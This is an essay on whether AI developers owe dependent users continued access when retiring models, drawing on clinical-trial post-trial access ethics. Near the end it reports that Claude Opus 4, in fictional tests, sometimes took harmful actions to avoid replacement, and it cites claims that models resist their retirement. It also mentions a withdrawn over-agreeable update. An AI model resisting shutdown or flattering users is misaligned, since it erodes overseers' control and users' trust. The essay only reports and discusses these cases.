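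The original argument for guaranteeing post-trial access to a drug is that it prevents exploitation. If a company tests a drug on people who will never be able to buy it, they bear the risks of a treatment that only richer patients will get. Some ethicists share this concern but don't think access should be mandatory. On the "fair benefits" view, which Ezekiel Emanuel and others developed, sponsors and host communities should negotiate a package that might include training, better clinics or the drug itself, with no single item required. Their model of fairness is an ideal market transaction, with full information and no force or fraud.

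Reidar Lie, one of the original proponents, later changed his mind. He argued that setting the terms of research is not like bargaining with a plumber, because the parties start from unjust conditions. Mastroleo adds that training staff and equipping clinics are costs of running a trial, and that everyone who later uses the resulting knowledge benefits from them, so it is unfair to deduct them from what participants are owed. Mastroleo would make care after research the default and have sponsors justify any departure from it, which is close to what the 2024 text says.

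A second argument appeals to reciprocity. *Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* (Iunes, Villar Uribe and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2003 definition by the International AIDS Society, which treated continued care as compensation for volunteers who had accepted risks and invasive procedures. This supports owing participants something, but if reciprocity were the only reason, money might do as well as continued treatment. The argument also fits the Declaration's conditions badly, because a participant whom the drug made ill took at least as much risk as one it helped, yet only the one it helped has a claim to more of the drug.

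The duty not to abandon a patient fits better because it depends on the patient's need. Kurihara and colleagues derive it from a doctor's ordinary obligations, which in their view still apply when the doctor is also a researcher. This duty explains why a participant's claim is strongest when they have nowhere else to go, and why referring them to another competent doctor can sometimes be enough. But it applies more obviously to doctors than to companies, and the researcher treating the participant usually cannot make or pay for the drug.

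### Objections to the duty

Palacios thinks that a promise of free treatment for life could, in some settings, become an undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that people accept risks they should refuse. The Declaration makes this harder to avoid because it requires researchers to tell volunteers about the arrangements before they consent. Mastroleo replies that a benefit is not undue merely because it is large, and that the offer cannot draw anyone into an unreasonable trial if a competent committee has already judged the risks acceptable. Mastroleo concedes that this argument depends on the quality of the committee.

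Cost is the sponsors' main objection. In 2017, 51 officials, judges, legislators, academics and patient representatives from seven Latin American countries and South Korea met in Santiago to discuss a hypothetical trial of a breast cancer drug, in which 30% of the patients would have benefited from six more months of treatment after the trial ended. Iunes and colleagues report that the group expected drawbacks if sponsors had a duty to provide treatment after trials, including less investment and weaker local research. The group still recommended the duty, and suggested tax incentives or a shared fund to soften these effects. No drug company took part, and the group predicted the drawbacks rather than measuring them. Kurihara and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that some sponsors have willingly changed their protocols when ethics required it, and that trial costs can be modest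 compared with marketing costs.

Giving participants a drug after a trial ends can also be unfair to patients who were never in the trial. Of two people with the same disease, one may get an expensive drug because she lived near a trial site. This is hardest to defend when a public health service pays, because the money comes out of everyone else's care. When the sponsor pays, patients outside the trial lose nothing directly, and the participant did take a risk that they did not.

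Finally, some regard continuing care as a duty of the state. Kurihara and colleagues report that the World Medical Association has taken this position, at least when the alternative is to place the duty on individual researchers. But health services normally pay for a drug only after a regulator has approved it and someone has assessed its value, which can take years. Kurihara and colleagues therefore want the sponsor to cover participants while the state works towards including the treatment in standard care.

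### What sponsors and governments do

Roche, the Swiss drug company, published its rules in 2013. Kelman, Kang and Crawford (2019), in *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants*, describe them from the company's side. Roche gives a participant the drug free of charge after a trial if the person has a life-threatening or severe condition and needs the drug to stay well, has no appropriate alternative, and, with their doctor, meets the legal requirements. It makes four exceptions:

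- The drug is on the market in the patient's country and reasonably accessible there, for example through insurance.
- Roche has stopped developing the drug, or data suggest that it does not work for that condition.
- Roche has reasonable safety concerns.
- Local law forbids the supply.

These rules are narrower than the Declaration, which has no threshold of severity. Companies sometimes abandon a drug for commercial reasons, and the second exception is worded broadly enough that this alone could end the supply to someone who is doing well on it. Kelman and colleagues say that the researcher and the local health system must then move the person to standard care. Under the 2024 Declaration, an ethics committee would have to approve such an exception.

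In practice, Roche often continues access through an extension study, in which everyone takes the drug and the company keeps collecting data. Its trials of etrolizumab for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, were to enrol up to 2,600 people in 44 countries. Participants could join an extension that was to run for up to seven years from the first enrolment, so those who joined late would get less time in it. After that, Roche would apply its criteria to each person individually.

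Kelman and colleagues also write that Roche is less likely to start a trial where basic health care cannot continue afterwards. This partly supports the argument about deterrence, although it can equally be read as a refusal to exploit people. In 2017, 93% of participation in Roche's trials was in high-income countries, which Kelman and colleagues attribute mainly to the specialised facilities the trials need.

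Brazil has made supplying the treatment after a trial a legal duty. Iunes and colleagues reported in 2019 that sponsors there had to supply it for an unspecified period or for as long as the participant benefited. Law 14,874, enacted in May 2024, still requires sponsors to supply it free, but makes this depend on an assessment of each participant and lists grounds for ending supply, such as a cure or a satisfactory alternative. Chile also imposes the duty by statute, on whoever obtained authorisation for the trial or holds the product's registration.

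Elsewhere, many trials have no plan. Iunes and colleagues cite a review of 312 trials on HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis from 2004 to 2007. Only four of them mentioned treatment after the trial. A later analysis of the European Union's trial register found no plan for 54% of trials in high-income countries and 38% in low- and middle-income ones. The two counts used different sources, so they don't establish a trend. Both also cover only what researchers wrote down, and nobody seems to have measured how many participants who needed a treatment afterwards received it.

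Participants can feel abandoned after a trial even when the plan for their later care is carried out. From 2012 to 2016, a trial in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, offered early HIV treatment through 22 new clinics close to people's homes, in an area with only three public ones. Researchers told participants from the start that their care would later move to the public clinics, where the drugs were free. Ngwenya, Iwuji and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of post-trial access views among study participants and stakeholders*, asked ten former participants and relatives to photograph life before, during and after the trial. Many had considered the nearby clinics as much a part of the treatment as the drugs, and described feeling abandoned. Some linked this abandonment to people who had stopped treatment and died.

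The accounts of ten people, some of whom were invited because a relative had died, cannot show that the closure caused any deaths, but they do show a gap in the Declaration's wording. The sponsor and the researchers had arranged continued access to the drug, but the participants missed everything else the trial had provided. A health official also doubted that the government had been free to negotiate the handover, saying that when researchers press for agreement, "Somebody ends up signing under pressure."

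### Psychedelic trials and the end of a therapeutic relationship

Trials of psychedelic drugs are the closest parallel to losing emotional support when a conversational model is retired, because the treatment includes a relationship. In a typical trial of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, participants take the drug one to three times. One or two guides, who are both researchers and therapists, stay with them for up to eight hours. Talking sessions beforehand build trust, and sessions afterwards, known as integration, help participants make sense of the experience.

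*When the Trial Ends* (Jacobs, Murphy-Beiner and colleagues, 2023) discusses a pilot study at Imperial College London that gave psilocybin to people whose depression had resisted up to eleven other treatments. A week after treatment, some participants' depression scores had fallen by at least half, but a third of these people relapsed within six months. They could not have another session, because the law allowed psilocybin only within the trial.

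Ian Rouiller, one of the 20 participants, co-authored the paper and co-founded an advocacy group for people in such trials. His depression lifted for about three months, then returned over the next three as he wrote increasingly desperate emails to the research team, who were kind but could do little. He considered the underground market, decided it was unsafe, and went back to antidepressants that mostly did not work. Four years passed before he got the treatment again, through another trial. At least three of the 20 obtained psychedelics elsewhere.

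Jacobs and colleagues argue that participants who relapse suffer a harm to their dignity that they could not have suffered without the trial, because they now know that relief is possible but out of reach. Rouiller's story supports this, though he also writes that he felt "incredibly fortunate" to take part, and one account cannot show how often the aftermath outweighs the months of relief. No one knows how many sessions are best, either. Jacobs and colleagues reply that a doctor choosing for one patient can give weight to the only treatment that has ever worked. The patient's long record of failed treatments does make it less likely that the improvement was chance, even though the pilot had no placebo group.

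Their argument about the relationship depends less on whether the drug works. They borrow a theory from the ethicists Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky, who hold that a researcher's duties grow with the participant's vulnerability, the lack of other help and the depth of the relationship. Psychedelic researchers deliberately build a deep relationship because the treatment may not work without one. They also bring up painful material that some participants are still dealing with when the scheduled sessions end. The usual referral to a family doctor may return these people to treatments that have already failed them.

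For this reason, Jacobs and colleagues prefer the term "post-trial care". Some participants may need the drug again, while others may need more talking sessions, a group of people who have been through the same thing, or frank advice about the risks of seeking psychedelics elsewhere. Imperial offered some such care after a later depression trial, when many participants took up counselling from an assistant psychologist.

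Critics can object that this turns research into health care, which some funders may not pay for. Jacobs and colleagues answer that health services do not yet offer such care, so providing it and recording the results is useful research. But they admit they have no compelling argument that any particular party should pay. For now, some therapists run low-cost integration groups, partly unpaid and without sponsor funding. Jacobs and colleagues call this unsustainable and unjust, since the whole trial depends on close relationships and the therapists alone bear the burden of ending them well.

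## Deciding which clinical duties carry over

The Declaration of Helsinki does not cover people who talk to ChatGPT, but some of the reasons behind its rule on post-trial access may apply to them. The reason for a duty determines who has to act on it. In *Post-Trial Access to Antiretrovirals*, Millum criticises ethicists who decide that trial participants deserve HIV treatment and then look for anybody able to supply it. If a researcher injures a participant, the researcher and the sponsor owe compensation, but a nearby government clinic does not. A general duty to help people in urgent need falls on everyone who can help, but it gives trial participants no priority over equally sick people who never joined a trial.

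*Reasons Why Post-Trial Access to Trial Drugs Should, or Need not be* (2011) counted 36 broad types of reason for and against providing this access in 75 publications, none of which mentioned more than 22. For chatbots, the important ones concern what users contributed and risked, whether they benefited, what else they could use, what the company told them, and who looks after their interests.

### What users contributed and risked

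Millum explains reciprocity with the example of an overgrown public path. If you clear it on your own initiative, the people who walk there owe you no payment, but if I hire you to clear it, I owe you payment. Likewise, researchers and sponsors are the ones who should give something back to participants, because they recruit them.

OpenAI recruited its users too, and gained from them. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day the company announced GPT-4o. OpenAI can train later models on conversations from its consumer plans unless users opt out. It also said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users also took a risk, because nobody knew what a year of nightly conversation would do to a lonely person. In April 2025, OpenAI released an over-agreeable update to the public and then withdrew it.

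However, chatbot users mostly got what they wanted right away, whereas a trial participant may have extra blood tests and receive a placebo. If developers owe reciprocity only to people whose burdens outweighed their benefits, OpenAI doesn't owe it to most of its users.

Reciprocity is also a weak justification for giving dependent users more than others. Millum points out that participants in the same trial generally contribute equally, whether or not they later need treatment. Likewise, two subscribers who each paid $20 a month contributed about the same, even if only one of them would be desperate without the model. Millum allows that equal shares could work like insurance, which covers everybody but pays out only to those in need. A developer could fund help for dependent users on that basis, but the amount would depend on users' contributions, which might be much less than the help costs.

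Compensation for harm depends on what the developer caused. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) judges harm by comparing a user's life with what it would have been without the AI companion and with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a woman was lonely before she found a companion app and is equally lonely after it closes. Compared with never having had the app, she may be no worse off. But if the app made her feel guilty whenever she tried to leave, and her friends drifted away in the meantime, a better-designed app would have left her with more friends, and the developer owes her something for that difference.

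*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for what patients suffer when support for a working brain implant ends and their symptoms return. The maker did not cause the original illness, so restitution alone would not oblige it to treat that illness indefinitely. Millum adds that people who knowingly accept a risk may have no claim if the harm occurs, unless their consent was defective or somebody was negligent. A developer who relies on this defence needs to show that users understood the risks, including that of becoming attached.

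### Benefit and alternatives

The Declaration's duty covers treatments that a trial has found beneficial. OpenAI released GPT-4o as a general assistant, not as a treatment that had passed a trial for depression or loneliness. The evidence on chatbots in general is mixed. Conversations with them can relieve loneliness for a while, yet ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Someone who says that GPT-4o got him through the winter may be right, but he might also have recovered by spring without it. A writer can more easily judge whether the model helped her, because she can compare two drafts.

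It is easier to test whether a successor is a comparable alternative. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten scripted user messages. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and a third OpenAI model, then had a language model score every reply out of ten. Average empathy was almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), but GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice (9.70 against 9.28).

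The averages hide some large differences between the models in individual conversations. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68. So a developer can replace a model with one that is equally warm on average and still make some conversations safer and others riskier.

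These results don't settle whether users lost something. Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and the team had not yet compared the tool's scores with those of human clinicians. Both models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room to show a difference. The test conversations also began with no history, whereas a person who has used GPT-4o for a year wants to know whether the new model can carry on the relationship. Wu found that 28% of the campaign posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. Campaigners are not typical users, but they had noticed something that a ten-message test could miss.

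Kelman and colleagues explain that under Roche's demanding standard, an alternative should leave participants no worse off after the study than they were during it. Applied to chatbots, this standard would rule out judging a successor only by its average score, because a user who does badly with it is worse off even if it suits everyone else.

### What the company said at the start

On one view in research ethics, a sponsor need not keep providing a treatment after a trial if it told volunteers beforehand that their access would end. Developers of brain implants disagree about this. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one describes the shock of a paralysed man who had trained for a long time to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton and had to give it up when the trial ended. Another calls such cases a grey area, because participants consent even though researchers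 repeatedly tell them that they may not benefit.

A chatbot company can make the same argument from its terms of service. Users are adults who agreed that the company could change or withdraw its products. They paid by the month, and a guarantee of several years would have cost more. If judges or critics can add duties that the contract left out, companies cannot know what they are selling. Anyone who wanted a permanent model could have run one with published weights on their own computer.

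This is a strong argument against a right to keep GPT-4o forever, and it became stronger after August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model and brought it back. Subscribers who followed the news then knew that it could disappear. Starting a new project with it that autumn was a more obvious risk than starting one a year earlier.

The argument is weaker as a defence of how a company ends access. A user who accepts that a service may end has not agreed to lose it overnight or in the middle of a crisis. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also doubt that accepting the terms at the start can cover all later use, since many people don't read the terms and nobody can foresee every use they will find for a general assistant. A person may sign up for help with a spreadsheet and be discussing a divorce six months later. By then the company knows far more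 about how people come to depend on the product than the user did when signing up.

According to *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a Dutch committee reviewing trials of brain-computer interfaces asked for more than disclosure. It wanted participants to know from the start that surgeons would remove the device, but it also wanted continued access, at no cost, for patients who wished to have it.

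### The missing doctor and the missing committee

A doctor who runs a trial has duties to the people in it that other doctors do not have. Richardson and Belsky, whose theory Jacobs and colleagues applied to psychedelic trials, argue that these duties arise because participants entrust researchers with medical details, test results and some control over their treatment. Millum notes that the resulting duty extends only to what the participant has entrusted. For example, researchers who monitor someone's HIV infection have a reason to help with it, but not with unrelated problems.

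A man who describes his depression to a company's chatbot every night may be entrusting it with information he has given to nobody else. But no employee has examined him or agreed to treat him, and the company may have told him that the model is not a therapist. The model cannot take on a doctor's duties, even if its replies are sympathetic, so any duties to him would belong to the company.

Joseph Fins, a physician and medical ethicist, argues that the companies behind brain implants should share a doctor's duty not to abandon patients. *The ethics of explantation* describes his principle that investigators and sponsors become responsible for continuing care, and for its cost, once a device is implanted. It also discusses a depression trial in which participants who had improved could keep the implant only if they or a donor paid for it. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because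 users can stop using a chatbot without surgery, but in both cases the person depends on a company to keep the product working, and no outside doctor or repairer can take over.

Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, argue that the moral considerations behind medical duties plausibly apply to developers when people rely on an assistant for essential needs. They do not claim that the duties themselves apply directly. Developers should then find out what users need, and should either have the competence to meet those needs or bring in experts who have it. Otherwise they should not build such products.

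Chatbot developers have no equivalent of the independent ethics committee. Each developer writes its own retirement policy and decides when to depart from it. Users can still have claims on the developer, because a committee enforces claims that exist without it. A defender of developers could object that duties designed for a supervised profession make no sense without the supervision, but that confuses having a claim with having someone to enforce it. The lack of a committee does mean that no independent body checks a developer's judgment that its users have an adequate alternative.

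### A novelist and an isolated man

Two hypothetical users of GPT-4o learn that the model will be gone in two weeks. One is a novelist who has written two-thirds of a book with it and likes how it handles her narrator's voice. She has friends, sleeps well and would be annoyed to lose the model. The other is a man of 58 who lives alone and became depressed after losing his job. He has talked to GPT-4o for an hour every night since October, feels somewhat better, and is on a waiting list for therapy.

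The table applies the conditions of the Declaration and of Roche's policy to them.

| Condition | Novelist | Isolated man |
|---|---|---|
| Serious condition | No | Yes, if depression still disrupts his daily life |
| Evidence of benefit | Good: she can compare drafts | Weak: he might have improved anyway |
| Continuing need | Until she finishes the book, but not for her health | Probable, at least until therapy starts |
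| No adequate alternative | Unlikely: she can try other models or hire an editor | Possible: therapy is months away and he may not take to the successor |
| No reasonable safety concern | Met | Doubtful: GPT-4o may miss signs of a crisis |

The novelist has no clinical claim, despite her good evidence of benefit, because she isn't ill. Roche judges severity by a condition's effect on survival and daily functioning and by the chance that it will get worse untreated. Even the Declaration, which is less strict, requires a health need.

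The isolated man has the need that the novelist lacks, but his case for keeping GPT-4o in particular is not straightforward. His improvement is weak evidence that GPT-4o helped. Roche would also stop supplying a drug if it had reasonable safety concerns, and Keeman and Keeman's results raise some concern about GPT-4o with lonely users. The clinical rules therefore support his claim to continuing care more clearly than his claim to GPT-4o. If he tried the successor for two weeks and stopped talking to anyone, his claim to the old model would be stronger, just as a patient's long record of failed treatments strengthens the case for the one that seemed to work.

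Millum's question about who owes what also applies to the isolated man. A health service owes him treatment because he is depressed, and owes the same to a depressed neighbour who has never used a chatbot. OpenAI could not fulfil any duty of its own to him by having him moved ahead of that neighbour in the queue. If it sends thousands of distressed users to a public helpline, it should help pay for the extra calls.

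Under the clinical rules, the company owes the novelist nothing, which seems too harsh if it encouraged her to build her work around its model. Any duty to her would need a justification that doesn't come from medicine.

### Promises and invited reliance

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates three duties that people often lump together as keeping one's word. The first is to take care not to lead others to expect something false when they would lose a lot by acting on it. The second is to take reasonable steps to prevent that loss if you have deliberately or carelessly created such an expectation. You might warn people in time, compensate them, or do what they expected. The third and strictest duty comes from a promise. If you assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, you must do it, rather than just warn or compensate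 them, unless they release you or you have a special justification.

Altman made a promise of this kind when he said there would be plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o. On Scanlon's account, OpenAI owed subscribers that notice even if some would have managed well without it, but the promise did not entitle them to keep the model.

Invited reliance covers more people and requires less of the company. A company that adds memory to a chatbot, presents it as a creative partner and encourages daily use should expect people to organise their work around it. Lai found that early protesters described the effort they had put into learning GPT-4o's quirks and building processes around its output, and that they found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex work. If the company could have foreseen this and said nothing about how long the model would last, it should help to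 prevent the loss. For the novelist, that could mean enough time to finish the book or help getting a similar voice from another model, but not access for her next three novels.

People lose most when relying on a product leads them to give up something else. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a programme that helps people get around cities, because an AI assistant already does the job. They call this material dependence, meaning that leaving the assistant would create practical difficulties, not just emotional ones. If the developer withdraws the assistant, the person loses both the assistant and the place on the programme. They argue that the developer should at least take steps to limit the harm, even when the market or a new regulation forces the withdrawal. The isolated man would have a similar claim if he had left the therapy waiting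 list because GPT-4o seemed to be enough, and a stronger one if the product had encouraged him to think so.

One objection is that companies regularly discontinue ordinary products that people rely on. Cafés close, television series end and perfume makers change their recipes. Some of these losses hurt. Knox and colleagues mention mourning ceremonies in Japan for Sony's robot dogs after repair services ended, and protests in 2013 when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, an online game in which people looked after virtual pets. Few would say that Electronic Arts should have run the game forever. If every loyal customer had a claim on the maker, companies would keep unpopular products going at other customers' expense, or avoid making anything people might love.

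For most users, this objection succeeds. Someone who just prefers GPT-4o's jokes is in the position of a regular at a café that closes. Even a café has duties to its customers, though, and if it sold a year's worth of breakfasts in advance, it can't close the next day and keep the money. Many products also remain usable after the maker stops supporting them. The owner of a robot dog still has the dog and can look for another repairer, while someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT keeps only the transcripts. Developers may also invite users to confide in a model regularly, which sellers of ordinary products like perfume don't do. The more a company encourages people to use its product for something they can't easily do without, the less its position resembles that of the café.

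### Vulnerability and one-sided power

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that when your interests are vulnerable to my choices, I have a special responsibility to protect them. This responsibility depends on neither promises nor encouragement, and it grows the more I can affect those interests. Parents, for example, have duties to children who never made a contract with them. Goodin thinks promises matter largely because they leave the other person vulnerable to being let down.

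Goodin also says that dependence becomes open to exploitation when one party has much more power and the other needs what that party supplies to protect a vital interest, has no other source of it, and cannot control whether the supply continues. The novelist's relationship with OpenAI is unequal, but she has other ways to finish a book, and a delayed book seldom threatens a vital interest. The isolated man comes closer to meeting these conditions, and would meet them all if he had no other support he could bear to use. His case may not be unusual. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which the users most attached to chatbots often struggled with low self-esteem and high social anxiety, both of which make it harder to replace a chatbot with support from people.

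Critics can reply that this is too demanding. A barman may know that one of his regulars speaks to nobody else all day, but he is still free to sell the bar. Goodin's argument could also apply to anyone able to help, including other AI companies and the user's neighbours. The developer differs from them because its own decision causes the loss, and because it controls the date and can warn users in advance. These facts support a duty to end the service considerately, as a decent barman might mention the sale to the regular and tell him about a lunch club, but not a duty to keep the service running for the user's sake.

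A more serious objection is that a duty to attached users rewards attachment. If a company keeps an old model for people who say they cannot cope without it, users learn that expressing distress can preserve their access, and those who quietly adapted get nothing. The company might also keep people in a relationship that is crowding out their friends. Because the most attached users are the hardest to move to another model, their claim would grow with every extra month of access.

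The objection is right that if the developer responds to dependence only with more of the same product, it will tend to entrench the dependence. But a duty to protect the isolated man's interests includes helping him need the model less. Helping him reach a therapist or a friend does this, and gives him little reason to exaggerate his distress. Similarly, doctors do not refuse to treat dependence on a painkiller for fear of rewarding it, nor do they assume that the prescription must continue for life.

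The duty also affects how companies design models. *The Deprecation Grief Protocol* (2026), a working paper written from the standpoint of a heavy user, argues that companies design for sustained personal interaction and then leave users to deal with the consequences when they change the model. If companies were responsible for more of those consequences, they would have less reason to encourage attachment. They might overreact by making every model cold, which would hurt people who benefit from a warm one. Tying the heaviest duties to manipulative design rather than to warmth would reduce that risk.

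Power matters even where nobody is especially vulnerable. Gabriel and colleagues point out that developers can make decisions that seriously affect users without facing comparable consequences. When a company retires a model, a subscriber may lose a year of accumulated work, while the company loses only $20 a month if that subscriber cancels. The natural remedy is a fair procedure, with reasons for the decision, a chance to object, and rules that the company cannot rewrite when they become inconvenient. Many campaigners wanted this. Among posts that made a specific demand, Wu found that 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% asked for compensation or other redress. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it classified demands, so the small gap between the top two means little.

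### What developers owe as dependence grows

Greater dependence means a larger loss to prevent. The more a developer has encouraged that dependence, the more of the cost it should bear. The available alternatives determine whether help with moving is enough or the user also needs longer access to the old model. A developer's duties therefore increase in roughly the following steps, each including those before it.

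1. The user prefers the old model but would soon manage without it. The developer owes a truthful announcement and whatever it has promised, including any promised notice.
2. The user's work would suffer for a time, but replacements exist. The developer owes enough time to finish or move the work, and a usable copy of what the user has put into the product.
3. The developer invited the reliance, for example by presenting the model as a long-term creative partner. It should also carry a fair share of the cost of moving, through practical help, a longer period of access or money. The novelist belongs here if OpenAI's encouragement led her to build the book around GPT-4o, and otherwise one step lower.
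4. The user relies on the model for emotional support or an essential daily task, and adequate help is available elsewhere. The developer should help the user reach it, pay for any extra burden that this places on public services, and check beforehand that the successor handles such conversations safely.
5. The user has the same kind of need, and no adequate help is available yet. If the developer encouraged the dependence, it owes continued access to the model, or to something that does the same job for this user, until an alternative is working. If it did not, it owes as much of this as it can provide at modest cost. In either case it may refuse when access is itself doing harm, but somebody independent should review the refusal. The isolated man reaches this step if he cannot use the successor and his therapy has not begun.

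## Choosing whether and how to keep the old model available

A developer that owes some users more time with a model can leave it in the app for everyone, keep it for a small group, or store the weights without letting anyone use them. These options differ widely in cost and in whom they help. The novelist needs the model for a few months, while some campaigners want it for life. The isolated man needs it, or something that works as well for him, until his therapy starts.

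### From indefinite hosting to a similar successor

Indefinite hosting means running the model with no end date. It serves every kind of dependent user, including people who never read announcements, but its cost grows with each new release. Users still can't be sure of keeping the model, because the company can set an end date at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some of the strongest arguments for indefinite hosting concern the models more than the users. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that developers should avoid retiring models because retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, adds that many models, especially older Claude models, express a strong aversion to their own retirement. A company that accepted this reasoning might have to keep a model running even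 if nobody wanted to talk to it.

With a fixed minimum lifetime, the developer promises to keep the model available until at least a stated date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives such a date for each active Claude model, about a year after release. This suits people with a project to finish and businesses that plan ahead, but the developer has to reserve chips until then even if hardly anybody is using the model. The date also doesn't depend on how long users need the model. Someone who starts using it ten months after release is guaranteed only about two more months. The minimum can also easily become the actual lifetime. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the dates in their API names, although Claude Haiku 4.5 is still active seven weeks after its earliest retirement date.

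A developer's minimum commitment does not bind the companies that resell its models. On 1 September 2026, GitHub removed four Claude models from most of Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026), although Anthropic still offered all four. GitHub kept one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans, presumably because they had paid for the year.

A paid legacy tier keeps the model in the app for people who pay, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026. Users have nothing new to learn, and their fees help cover the cost. But it excludes people who can't afford it, perhaps because they have lost their jobs. In workplaces and universities, the person who needs the model may not control access to it. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, older models are available only if an administrator switches them on, and only for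 a limited transition period. A paid tier also gives the company a reason to encourage attachment, since the most attached users will pay the most. Capping the price at that of an ordinary subscription would weaken that incentive.

Some developers remove the old model from the app but keep it in the API, or limit access to people who apply. Either option serves programmers and researchers, and costs less because few people use it. It does little for people who know only the app, because they would need a developer account and a program to send messages, and would start without the notes the app had saved.

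The API may not offer the version people used in the app, or may offer it only briefly. OpenAI never saved `chatgpt-4o-latest` as a dated snapshot. When the company announced that the model would leave the API, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the schedule did not apply to ChatGPT. But anyone who moved to the API on GPT-4o's last day in the app could use the familiar version for only four more days.

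OpenAI tells software developers that some of them may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning chips reserved for one customer. The maker of a companion app could ask for this, but the app's users could not.

Releasing the weights is the only one of these options that a developer cannot reverse, so in one respect it gives users more security than any promise of hosting. But few users could run the model at home. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200 chips, the kind of machine that a very large model needs. Most users would therefore depend on a new host, which might be less careful than the old one, and they would lose the app's memory and tools. The developer would reveal trade secrets and could not add safeguards later or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic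 Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls the demand for release unreasonable because of the trade secrets. He quotes Janus, who suggests that a trusted third party could run old models instead.

A developer can also preserve the weights without giving anyone access. Most seem to do this already: *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that developers almost never delete the models they retire. Storage is cheap, since even a very large model fits on an ordinary hard drive. Preserving the weights doesn't help users immediately, but every later remedy depends on it. To bring back the character that users knew, the developer would also have to save the system instructions and the software that handled memory.

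The weakest option is a successor that imitates the old model's style. It costs little extra because everyone uses the same new model, and it may satisfy people who mainly miss a warm tone. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests asking Claude to review conversations the user enjoyed and write instructions for itself based on them, but acknowledges that such methods "can only go so far". Developers also retire successors. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models it had adjusted to suit GPT-4o's users, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. In the API, its recommended replacement for `chatgpt-4o-latest` remained available until July.

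### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

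Anthropic gave four reasons for treating retirement as a loss. Some users value a particular model's character even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study old models. Models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences, though Anthropic called this the most speculative reason. Retirement may also provoke dangerous behaviour. In fictional tests where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid being replaced.

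Some people who reject some of these reasons still support the policy. Willison, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, dismissed the two about the models themselves as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that the four reasons add up to a considerable case, but rejects the one about dangerous behaviour. Haggstrom argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, it should not have deployed that AI.

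Haggstrom mainly objects that Anthropic's promise to keep model weights has no exceptions. If Anthropic discovered months after release that a model could help people build biological weapons, it would still have to keep the weights, which someone could steal or an AI could copy out. A reader replied that the company could store them offline, let safety researchers study them and set a date for deletion. That would deal with most of the risk, but the published commitment doesn't include such an arrangement.

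For users, the commitment mainly preserves the possibility that a retired model could return later. Users also benefited directly from a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. Its answers were mostly neutral but included a request for more support for people attached to particular models, and Anthropic responded by publishing guidance on adapting to new ones.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company said that all paying users of the Claude app could keep using the model and that others could request access through the API. It said it intended to grant these requests liberally. It also gave the model a newsletter, because Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections during its interview. Staff would review the weekly essays but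 not edit them.

Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. It described the model as honest, playful and emotionally sensitive, and as its best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024. These are reasons to value Opus 3, but they don't show that its users would have suffered more from losing it than users of other models. Someone who had built a business on Claude Sonnet 3.7, or talked to it every night, could have had just as strong a claim to keeping it. Anthropic did not promise to treat other models the same way and called the decision an early, experimental step.

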